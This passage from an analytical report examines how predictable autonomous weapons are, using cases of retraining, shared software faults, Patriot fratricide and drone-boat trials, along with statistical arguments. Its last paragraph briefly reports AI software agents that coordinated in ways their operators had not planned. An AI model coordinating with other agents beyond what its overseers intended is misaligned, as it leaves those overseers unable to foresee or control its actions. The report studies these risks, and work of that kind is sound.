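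If k is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from a boundary may approach it at up to 100 metres per second, and an aircraft 100 metres away at up to 10. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so an aircraft that obeys the rule never crosses it. The system on the X-62A blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft safe. It passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits.

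A human pilot gave the commands in those tests, so they did not show how the system handles newly revised learned software. Later work has come closer to showing this. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the X-62A team tested stronger rules in April 2026 to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an AI agent also made 27 intercepts over eight flights that month using live infrared data. By July, AI was flying modified standard F-16s, and DARPA (2026) explained that the pilot on board can take back control by flipping a switch.

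A fixed limit can stay in force through any number of software updates. But like the written rules that restrict a trained model, it covers only what instruments can measure, so it can't prevent a retrained recogniser from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

### Retraining in Ukraine

In Ukraine, developers update models for drones that are already in combat. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a US think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, found that companies prefer small models trained on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain when conditions change. The data come from the companies' own combat operations, social media and the defence ministry. An enemy could plant misleading pictures on social media, so developers need to check where their data come from.

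In 2026 Ukraine opened a platform that gives companies and allies constantly updated data for training AI models. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying it includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Battlefield Data Powers AI Revolution in Warfare*, the videos show attacks on soldiers and vehicles, and drivers swerving to escape. This footage is very relevant to the war, but it probably over-represents what pilots chose to chase, and a model also needs many images of what they left alone.

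None of these accounts describes how often developers retrain a drone's model or how much testing a new version gets before soldiers use it. The testing matters more for predictability, since users could know more about a model that is retrained often and tested thoroughly each time than about one that was tested once, long ago.

Some sources claim that weapons already learn by themselves. CSIS writes that machine learning lets a system learn from each operation, but does not explain whether the drone changes itself or its developers update it. It adds that battlefield use is still limited to basic recognition and tracking. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) claims that the Hornet attack drone adapts to changing conditions autonomously, but offers no evidence, and "adapting" might only mean steering around jamming. It also credits Ukraine with developing the Hornet, which RFE/RL,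 a US-funded broadcaster, describes as American-made. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of research on trust in autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) state as a general fact that such weapons use self-learning to adapt over time, but give no example.

Against these claims, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones still needed people to modify and train their models for new or complex environments. None of this evidence documents a weapon that changes its own model in the field. One may exist, since armed forces keep such details secret. But without a combat record, analysts for now have to judge the risks of self-learning weapons from how the learning works and from civilian systems.

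### Whether to prohibit weapons that learn in the field

Wallach told states in 2016 that it would be "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. He argued that only exhaustive testing could reveal whether a complex system will behave unexpectedly, and that nobody can retest a system that never stops learning. The ICRC has since asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This prohibition would cover many self-learning weapons, but on the grounds of unpredictability rather than learning itself.

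In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons. One is evolution, meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations. Another is that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. The paper appears to count a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five, which would allow a self-learning weapon with an off switch.

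The main argument against banning updates is that a frozen model goes out of date. Russian forces have painted trucks with bold stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that a recogniser would need retraining on thousands of images of the striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint and make more retraining necessary. Pictures of a truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared. Under a ban on updates, the recogniser would become less accurate as the enemy adapted, and users relying on old test results would overestimate its performance even though the model had not changed.

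But this is an argument for retraining, which people can do without letting the weapon change itself. A single drone would also be slow to collect examples of a new paint scheme. If it saw 20 different striped trucks on each flight, it would need 50 flights to see 1,000. Developers who pool pictures from 500 such drones could have up to 10,000 after one flight each. Self-learning would be faster only if the weapon could learn from very few examples, or if it spent so long out of contact that nobody could send it an update.

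Some self-adjustment is fairly easy to predict. A drone might correct its steering for a bent wing, within a range that engineers have tested at many points, while its target recogniser stays fixed. Wallach's objection is much weaker here, because the testers have covered the states the system can reach. They can't cover all the states of a recogniser with millions of adjustable numbers. A prohibition that applied only to changes in what a weapon attacks would deal with most of the danger and still allow the steering correction.

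Whether such a prohibition would make weapons much less effective depends on how quickly enemies adapt compared with how quickly developers can update the weapons. If an enemy changes its paint every 20 days and developers need five days to collect pictures, retrain, test and release a new version, the recogniser is out of date a quarter of the time. If the enemy changes its paint every five days, the recogniser is always out of date. Ukraine's developers and armed forces may know the real figures, but they have not published them.

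A trial could settle more of the dispute. Testers could start with identical copies of a weapon, leave some unchanged, retrain others between missions and let the rest update themselves. They could then run all of them for months against people who repaint vehicles and try to teach the weapons false lessons. They would need to count simulated attacks on civilian objects as well as hits on targets, and measure how far the self-updating copies drifted from their original test results and from one another. If the self-updating copies stayed close to a forecast made at the start and clearly outperformed the retrained ones, the case for prohibition would be much weaker. If they did better only on average, while a few copies learned to attack buses, the trial would support Wallach's concern.

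## The scale and length of a deployment

Identical copies of a weapon are easier to predict than copies that have each learned something different, but they also share their defects. How much those defects matter depends on how many attacks the weapons make, how wide an area they cover and how long they stay active. These three factors affect a forecast in different ways. A ship's gun may fire a thousand times in the same stretch of sea, while a single loitering munition may cross ten towns and attack only once. The ICRC (2026) wants legal limits on all three factors, which a later section discusses.

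### More attacks

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that any given attack is wrongful, for example because the weapon hits a bus. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that an error in one attack makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. For n attacks:

Expected number of wrongful attacks = n × 0.001

Chance of at least one = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

A user who can be 99.9 per cent sure that a single attack will not be wrongful should still expect one wrongful attack when planning 1,000. The chance of at least one is only 63 per cent, because one run of 1,000 attacks may contain several errors and another may contain none.

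Large deployments expose failures that tests miss. If an error has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each use, testers who run 1,000 trials have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, but an army that makes 50,000 attacks can expect to see it five times. Such numbers are realistic for modern war. Ukraine's defence minister says the country's shared training data alone come from tens of thousands of combat flights. That count doesn't show how many flights involved autonomy, but it shows how often an army might use an autonomous drone if it had one.

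If errors are independent, the total number of wrongful attacks also becomes easier to forecast as the number of attacks grows. At one error in a thousand, 100,000 attacks will produce about 100 wrongful ones, and 19 times out of 20 the number will be between about 80 and 120. A million attacks will produce about 1,000, usually between 940 and 1,060. The range is wider, but it is a smaller share of the total. A commander could therefore forecast the harm from a whole campaign quite accurately without knowing which attacks will go wrong.

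This assumes that the commander knows the error rate. According to CNAS, people often can't accurately predict the rate of accidents in complex systems. A large deployment will eventually provide the data for a good estimate, but those data include the wrongful attacks the commander wanted to avoid.

### When every copy has the same fault

If every copy of a weapon runs the same software, errors caused by a defect in that software are not independent. CNAS cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. Even at those lower rates, the 20 million lines of code in an F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, and every aircraft with that software would have the same ones. Most of them may never matter.

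Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that something in the area of operations triggers a shared fault that makes all 1,000 attacks wrongful. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.001 × 1,000, or one, but the likely outcomes are very different.

| Wrongful attacks out of 1,000 | Chance if errors are independent | Chance with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
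| One | 36.8% | 0 |
| Two or three | 24.5% | 0 |
| Four or more, but not all | 1.9% | 0 |
| All 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.1% |

With the shared fault, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 attacks is wrongful and a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them are. The average is one wrongful attack, although exactly one can never happen. Making more attacks doesn't make the total easier to forecast. If the army makes 100,000 attacks, the chance that none goes wrong is still 99.9 per cent, but the worst case rises to 100,000 wrongful attacks.

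A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability when weapons can share a fault. If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand attacks, an army would almost never complete 10,000 attacks without one, so a clean record of that length would show that the true rate is lower. But if errors come from a shared fault, 10,000 clean attacks show only that the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred.

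Most real cases probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the copies always succeed or fail together. If every pair of attacks has the same correlation, then for predicting the average error rate, n attacks are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of any two attacks have a correlation of just 0.01, the average outcome of 1,000 attacks is only as predictable as that of about 91 independent attacks. Adding more attacks can never make the average more predictable than that of 100 independent ones.

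Copies with a shared fault fail together only if they meet its trigger together. If each drone has its own small chance of meeting the trigger on a separate flight, the errors will look independent even though the defect is the same. An army can therefore reduce the danger by sending a few copies ahead of the rest. It could also divide the weapons among ten versions of the software. If each version had its own one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would rise to about 1 per cent, but the failure of a single version would spoil 100 attacks instead of 1,000. The expected number of spoiled attacks would still be one. Dividing the weapons this way only works if the versions have different faults, which is doubtful if their developers trained them all on the same images.

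Human soldiers make mistakes too, but CNAS argues that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way. That seems right for misjudgements on the spot, but it is less convincing for mistakes that begin with shared information. The outdated intelligence reportedly behind the strike on the school in Minab, for example, could have misled any crew that received it. People who approve a machine's proposals may also repeat its errors. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that over-reliance on automated systems has caused accidents in fields from aviation to medicine.

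### A wider area

The area a weapon covers increases with the square of its search radius. A circle with a radius of 2 kilometres covers about 13 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 20 kilometres covers about 1,260. Suppose 50 kinds of unusual object might confuse the weapon, and each kind has a one in a thousand chance of being present in any given square kilometre. The user should expect fewer than one of the 50 kinds in the small circle and about 36 in the large one.

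A wider area increases the number of situations the weapon might encounter, including some the user won't have thought of. It also makes those situations harder to check in advance. Someone who fires a homing missile at a known radar can find out whether there are houses next to it. As CNAS points out, someone who releases a Harpy to search an area for radars can judge only the likely harm from attacking radars in that area in general.

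In February 2007, a move to a new area exposed a shared fault in the F-22, then the US Air Force's newest fighter. Twelve of the jets left Hawaii for Japan on the F-22's first overseas deployment. According to Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, navigation systems failed on six of them, and the whole squadron turned back. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reported that the fault appeared as the jets crossed the International Date Line and also hindered communications. Several pilots tried to restart their systems without success, and the jets returned to Hawaii with help from tanker aircraft.

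When FlightGlobal asked about the International Date Line, the air force did not at first confirm it as the cause and acknowledged only a software problem involving navigation. The air force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), did not mention the date line either.

People also disagreed about how serious the failure was. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the general in command of the 13th Air Force, who called it "a minor issue". In a CNN interview reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, a retired general said the jets had lost "all systems", including fuel systems, and could have been in real trouble in bad weather. CNAS cites the same CNN broadcast as saying that eight jets suffered a total computer failure. The figure of six and the loss of navigation are better supported, because they come from reports that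 relied on serving officers and official spokesmen.

None of these accounts explains why the other six jets kept their navigation. They may have been flying further back and not yet reached the date line. The air force still treated the fault as common to every F-22 and corrected all 87 in the fleet. The squadron had previously taken its jets to Alaska, but more flights on that side of the line would not have exposed the fault, because only crossing the line could trigger it. Each F-22 had a pilot who could follow a tanker home, whereas a group of autonomous weapons with a similar fault would have had nobody on board to do so.

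### Longer missions

The longer a weapon stays active, the less its user can rely on what they knew at launch. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each hour that something important changes in the target area. The chance that nothing important has changed after t hours is then 0.9 to the power of t. The table applies this invented rate to the flight times of several weapons. CNAS published the flight times in 2016, except for the Harpy's nine hours, which its maker claims.

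| Weapon | Time in the air | Chance that nothing important has changed |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a US anti-radar missile | 4.5 minutes | 99% |
| Harpy (CNAS's figure) | 2.5 hours | 77% |
| Harpy (maker's figure) | 9 hours | 39% |
| Hypothetical armed drone with long endurance | 24 hours | 8% |

The two Harpy figures may describe different versions of the weapon. The difference matters to a user because, at this rate of change, the longer flight is about half as likely to end in the situation the user planned for.

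UNIDIR lists changes in the environment after launch and changes in the context for using lethal force as separate possible causes of failure. A weapon's camera may record a column of refugees entering the search area, but a ceasefire doesn't change how tanks and radars look. Better sensors won't detect a ceasefire, so someone has to send the weapon a command to stop.

CNAS describes a similar problem before a war starts. A Harpy can't return to base, so releasing one amounts to a decision to use force. But a drone that can return might patrol a disputed area for days during a crisis. If it is fully autonomous, its user may in effect have left the decision to start a war to the drone.

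Weapons that stay active indefinitely are the hardest to predict, because the user would have to forecast who will be in the area years later. A landmine can remain dangerous after the army that laid it has left. An autonomous weapon that stops responding to commands could also remain dangerous for as long as its power lasts. CNAS credits the researcher John Borrie with the idea that such a weapon could cause "accidental mining", making a wide area too dangerous to enter even if the weapon never attacks anyone.

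### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

A long deployment can also change how the weapon itself works. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery there failed to track the missile and did not fire at it. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, the battery had been running for over 100 hours and its calculation of time had become inaccurate.

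The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, then converted the count into seconds. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every count. To follow a Scud, it used the time and the missile's speed to predict where the missile would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. As the timing error grew, the range gate moved away from the missile.

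| Hours of running | Timing error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Scud would be outside the Patriot's range gate. The army could have worked this out two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Project officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, and because the error grew in proportion to time, that would happen after 20 hours. Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place.

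On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Switching the system off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A single 20-hour test could have exposed this failure, but a thousand one-hour tests would not have, because the range gate would have shifted by only 7 metres in each. The failure was highly predictable in principle, since the software followed written rules and the error grew by the same amount every hour. The crew still could not foresee it, because nobody had told them how many hours of running would cause it.

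### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Paul Scharre argues in his CNAS study that the danger from a failing autonomous weapon depends heavily on how much damage it can do before a person can intervene, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's warhead and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes someone to correct it. An army must also add up the damage potential of all the copies in use at once, since they may have the same fault.

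If every attack is wrongful once the fault appears, a simple version of the argument is:

Wrongful attacks = number of copies × the smaller of (ammunition per copy) and (attacks per hour × hours until someone intervenes)

Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and wrongly fires one every ten minutes. It makes three wrongful attacks if an operator stops it after half an hour, and eight if nobody can contact it. A hundred such drones would make 300 or 800. If each drone must wait for approval before every strike, a person who notices the first mistake can refuse the rest.

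Scharre allows that autonomous weapons may fail less often than weapons under human control, but argues that the consequences could still be far worse. He also thinks a person watching the weapon may be unable to stop it, and compares this to a driver who is supposed to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic. Commanders may also choose to give up the chance to intervene. UNIDIR points out that a commander who wants to surprise the enemy may value radio silence more than the ability to monitor a weapon. And people can't correct a fault they don't know about, as at Dhahran, even though the remedy took less than two minutes.

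One reply is that a munition that can attack only once and soon runs out of fuel can do only limited damage, because it will stop without anyone's help. Scharre's own comparison of anti-radar weapons supports this to some extent. A faulty HARM has only a few minutes to find a wrong target, while a faulty Harpy has much longer but can still hit only one, and its user can decide not to launch any more.

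The reply is weaker for large numbers of munitions, because the user may be unable to recall those already in the air. If an army launches them at a steady rate, the number in the air is at most:

launches per hour × hours of endurance

If an army launches ten munitions an hour, it will have about one HARM in the air on average, but up to 25 Harpies using CNAS's figure for endurance, or up to 90 using the manufacturer's. Short endurance therefore helps if the army launches munitions gradually and learns the result of each attack quickly. It helps much less if the army launches 1,000 munitions within a few minutes, because a shared fault could cause 1,000 wrongful attacks, one per munition, before anyone finds out.

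Short flights also give the user regular chances to update a forecast. An army could cover an area for 24 hours by launching 24 munitions in turn, each with an endurance of one hour. If the user checks the area before every launch, the chance that nothing important has changed since the last check stays at or above 90 per cent throughout each flight, at the rate of change assumed earlier. If the user checks only before the first launch, the information gets as old as it would on a single 24-hour flight.

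A fuel limit restricts how long a weapon can operate even if everyone forgets about the limit. The Patriot's designers assumed it would be used for short periods, but the battery at Dhahran could keep running long after it could no longer track a Scud.

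## Friendly systems acting together

Autonomous weapons that work side by side can fail together because they share a fault, but they can also fail because of how they interact, even if none of them is faulty. For example, a drone that attacks the nearest enemy vehicle may do well in every test on its own, but if an army releases ten of them from one spot towards a column of ten vehicles, all ten may dive at the leading one. Engineers can prevent this by having the drones transmit their choice of target to one another. Each drone's behaviour then depends on messages from the others, which a test of a single drone leaves out.

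### Why testing each system alone is not enough

The number of possible pairs in a group of n systems is:

n(n − 1) / 2

Each system can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. The last column of the table assumes that each system is always in one of ten states, such as searching, tracking or returning to base.

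| Systems | Pairs | Groups of three | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

If it took a minute to test one pair, testing every pair among 1,000 systems would take 347 days without a break.

These counts overstate the problem in some ways. Copies of the same weapon make only one kind of pair, and two copies with ten states each can meet in 55 combinations of states, which testers could cover in an afternoon. But 100 copies still have more than 4 trillion combinations, even if it makes no difference which copy is in which state. Engineers can also reduce the number of pairs by keeping systems apart. If they split 100 drones into 20 teams of five and give each team its own area, only 200 pairs can meet instead of 4,950.

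The rules for sharing information can matter as much as the number of systems. Suppose that in any hour each of ten drones has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking something for a missile launcher, independently of the others. If all ten act on a report from any one of them, the group has a 9.6 per cent chance of acting on a false report. If they wait for reports from two drones, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. Tests of single drones would not show this difference, because each drone's error rate is 1 per cent in both cases. The lower figure depends on the errors being independent, and a building that looks like a launcher could easily cause two drones to make the same mistake.

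### Emergent behaviour in a simple flock

A much-studied example of emergent behaviour, conduct that no one has written into any single member of a group, comes from a 1995 computer simulation by Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. Particles move around a square at constant speed, and any that leave on one side return on the opposite side. At every step, each particle follows one rule:

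new direction = average direction of all particles nearby + random error

The average includes the particle itself. The error lies between −η/2 and +η/2, so η measures the amount of noise. No particle leads, and none has a destination. The degree of common motion is:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N × speed)

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the velocities of the N particles. The result is close to 0 when they move in random directions and 1 when they all move the same way.

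In a square 7 units wide with noise of 2 radians, 300 particles moved mostly at random. In a square 5 units wide with noise of 0.1 radians, they all moved in the same direction. At the same low noise in a square 25 units wide, they formed separate groups that moved in different directions. Common motion appeared once the noise fell below one threshold or the density rose above another. In one series of runs, Vicsek and colleagues estimated the noise threshold for very large groups at about 2.9 radians, so each particle's direction could be off by up to 83 degrees either way before the group lost its common direction.

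In these simulations, common motion fell steeply as the noise approached the threshold. It was roughly proportional to the distance below the threshold raised to the power of 0.45. By that formula, the group loses nearly two thirds of its common motion when the noise rises from 10 per cent below the threshold to 1 per cent below it.

Physicists have argued over whether the change is steep but continuous or a sudden jump. Vicsek and colleagues called it continuous. Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (2004), simulated larger groups, found a jump, and concluded that the earlier curve looked smooth because it came from too few particles. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), a review of the dispute, presents runs with up to 131,044 particles in which the change still looks continuous. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites work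 that compares the change to the one between a liquid and a gas, with hysteresis, meaning the group's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions.

Both sides find that a small change near the threshold has a large effect, and this matters more than their disagreement to someone who wants to predict a few hundred drones. Jamming could add noise to the headings of drones that follow their neighbours, and losses would make the swarm less dense. A swarm that coped well with moderate jamming in a trial might therefore break up under slightly heavier jamming. If there is hysteresis, it might not re-form until the jamming had fallen well below the level that broke it up.

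A small trial may also be a poor guide to how a large swarm will behave. Grégoire and Chaté added forces that hold the particles together, then gradually strengthened their tendency to align. A group of 4,096 stayed together as it began to move, but a group of 16,384 split into several parts joined by thin strands before rejoining.

However, the overall motion of a group can be easier to predict than the motion of any member. When 300 particles move at random, vₐ is typically about 0.05, so the group hardly goes anywhere, although nobody can predict where a given particle will be. When they move together, one direction describes nearly all of them. The rule does not determine which direction, so a forecaster can predict that the particles will move together but not which way. A commander can remove this uncertainty by giving a swarm a destination, but it is still hard to foresee which drone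 will attack or from which side, and the safety of someone living near the target may depend on that.

The particles are points that cannot collide, run out of fuel or attack anything. The model shows that simple rules can produce thresholds, but engineers would have to find the thresholds of a real swarm by testing that swarm.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, led the army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

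On 22 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radar missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery's computer identified anti-radar missiles by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired because they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

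The identification equipment failed on both the Tornado and the battery. A battery can send an aircraft a radio signal that triggers a coded reply. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

The network was also incomplete. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The inquiry thought the missing connection might also explain why the battery did not have the unencrypted codes.

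*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules and that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. But a silent transponder was dangerous only because the battery's criteria were so broad and the crew lacked other information. The British account is more useful for prediction because it identifies several conditions that people could have checked beforehand.

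After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming missile to a command centre. Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

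That order caused a launch even though automatic mode and the standby setting both worked as designed. Together, they turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The second battery's report may also have seemed to confirm the first, but if the same interference affected both batteries' radars, two reports were hardly better evidence than one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It counted a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one. The board judged that the Patriot had done well against its intended targets, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights. With about 60 batteries in the field, there were up to 2.5 million possible meetings between a flight and a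 battery, of which two ended in a shootdown. At that rate, a test of 100,000 such meetings would have had a 92 per cent chance of producing no shootdowns. The real rate per meeting was probably higher, since most flights never came near most batteries.

Engineers cannot safely estimate the danger by multiplying the failure rates of the separate parts, because one fault can disable several parts at once. Suppose an aircraft has three protections: its coded reply, the battery's other codes and the crew's view of the airspace. Each fails once in 100 encounters. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million encounters. But if one missing communications link takes away both the battery's other codes and the crew's wider view, all three fail together once in 10,000.

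Some people had foreseen this kind of accident. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley had warned the army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode, and calls the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. The exercise results and Hawley's warning would have been enough to justify the tighter criteria that the British inquiry later thought the battery should have had, and the greater operator control that the Defense Science Board recommended, even though nobody could have used them to predict which aircraft would be in danger on which night.

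People in control of weapons can still mistake friendly forces for enemies, though they can at least question an order that makes no sense. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the navy's own jets. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer on watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire after the first word of an engagement. In March 2026 three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays unconfirmed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. CNA (2017), a US research organisation, warns that the difficulty of getting military systems to work together already raises the risk of friendly fire, and that this difficulty could be even greater with autonomous systems.

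### Trials of autonomous boats and aircraft

The US Navy wants fleets of drone boats that can move in swarms without human command, and its tests in 2025 produced several failures. In July, one boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, says that rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and the support boat towing it capsized. The support boat's captain went into the water, but rescuers got him out.

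An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. If the account is right, testing the boats and the software separately would not have been enough, because some of the failures were in the communication between them.

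In May 2025 the navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on software from Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a critical blog post based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the boats rejected their inputs and idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Stopping may well be the safest response for a lone boat that has lost its instructions, but in a group, a stopped boat is an obstacle, as the July collision showed. Engineers choosing how a system responds to a fault therefore need to check whether the response is still safe when other systems are close by and moving fast.

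The results published in 2026 are better, but they provide little evidence about large groups. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that one navy boat operated off California for 192 hours with nobody on board and no escort. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports an announcement by the shipbuilder HII that two of its boats had passed government trials, some in degraded conditions. A fleet of 30 boats has 435 pairwise interactions to test, compared with one for a pair of boats.

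Trials with aircraft often fill out the group with simulated members. *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026) describes a flight in December 2025 in which two autonomous jets operated with a virtual fighter and two simulated enemies. Only one of the ten pairs among those five aircraft consisted of two real jets, and the other nine could not reveal any radio delay or interference that nobody had modelled. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the navy successfully tested a system for sharing information among autonomous aircraft.

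The navy is expanding its fleet of unmanned vessels before more evidence is available. In late September it announced contracts for 30 medium-sized ones (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*), and in October one such vessel went on the type's first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). These accounts don't give collision rates or say how often a group did something its operators had not expected, so outsiders can't tell whether the problems of 2025 have gone away or the later trials were easier.

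### What a commander can foresee under each kind of coordination

Engineers can coordinate a group by giving one controller authority over it, by giving every member simple rules for responding to its neighbours, or by training the members to work together.

| Coordination | Easier to foresee | Harder to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | Which system gets which task | What systems do when they lose contact |
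| Local rules | The overall pattern, in conditions like those tested | Individual actions, and sudden changes near a threshold |
| Learned coordination | The success rate, in missions like those in training | The methods, and the effect of new partners |

Central control lets a commander predict the group's behaviour in the most detail, as long as communications work. If each of 100 drones has a 99 per cent chance of staying in contact, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them will. The commander therefore also needs to know what a drone does when it loses contact. Poor communications also affected the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. Central control has the further risk that one mistake by the controller can affect the whole group at once.

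A swarm in which each drone follows local rules has no central controller, so it can't be disabled by losing one. If engineers have tested the swarm at full size and under realistic jamming, a commander can reasonably predict that it will spread out over an area or stay together. It is much harder to predict which drone will find which target.

Systems that learn to coordinate may come to rely on habits that nobody chose. Suppose two companies each train boats to avoid head-on collisions. One company's boats learn to pass on the left and the other's learn to pass on the right. Each fleet of 50 has no collisions on its own. If the navy combines them, 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs will steer into each other when they meet head-on. A written rule about which side to pass on would prevent this, but someone would first have to notice that the boats need one.

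In an OpenAI test in July 2026, about 1,200 AI software agents also coordinated in ways their operators had not planned (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were not weapons, so the case is evidence about what large groups of capable agents can do, but not about how often a drone swarm would do it.

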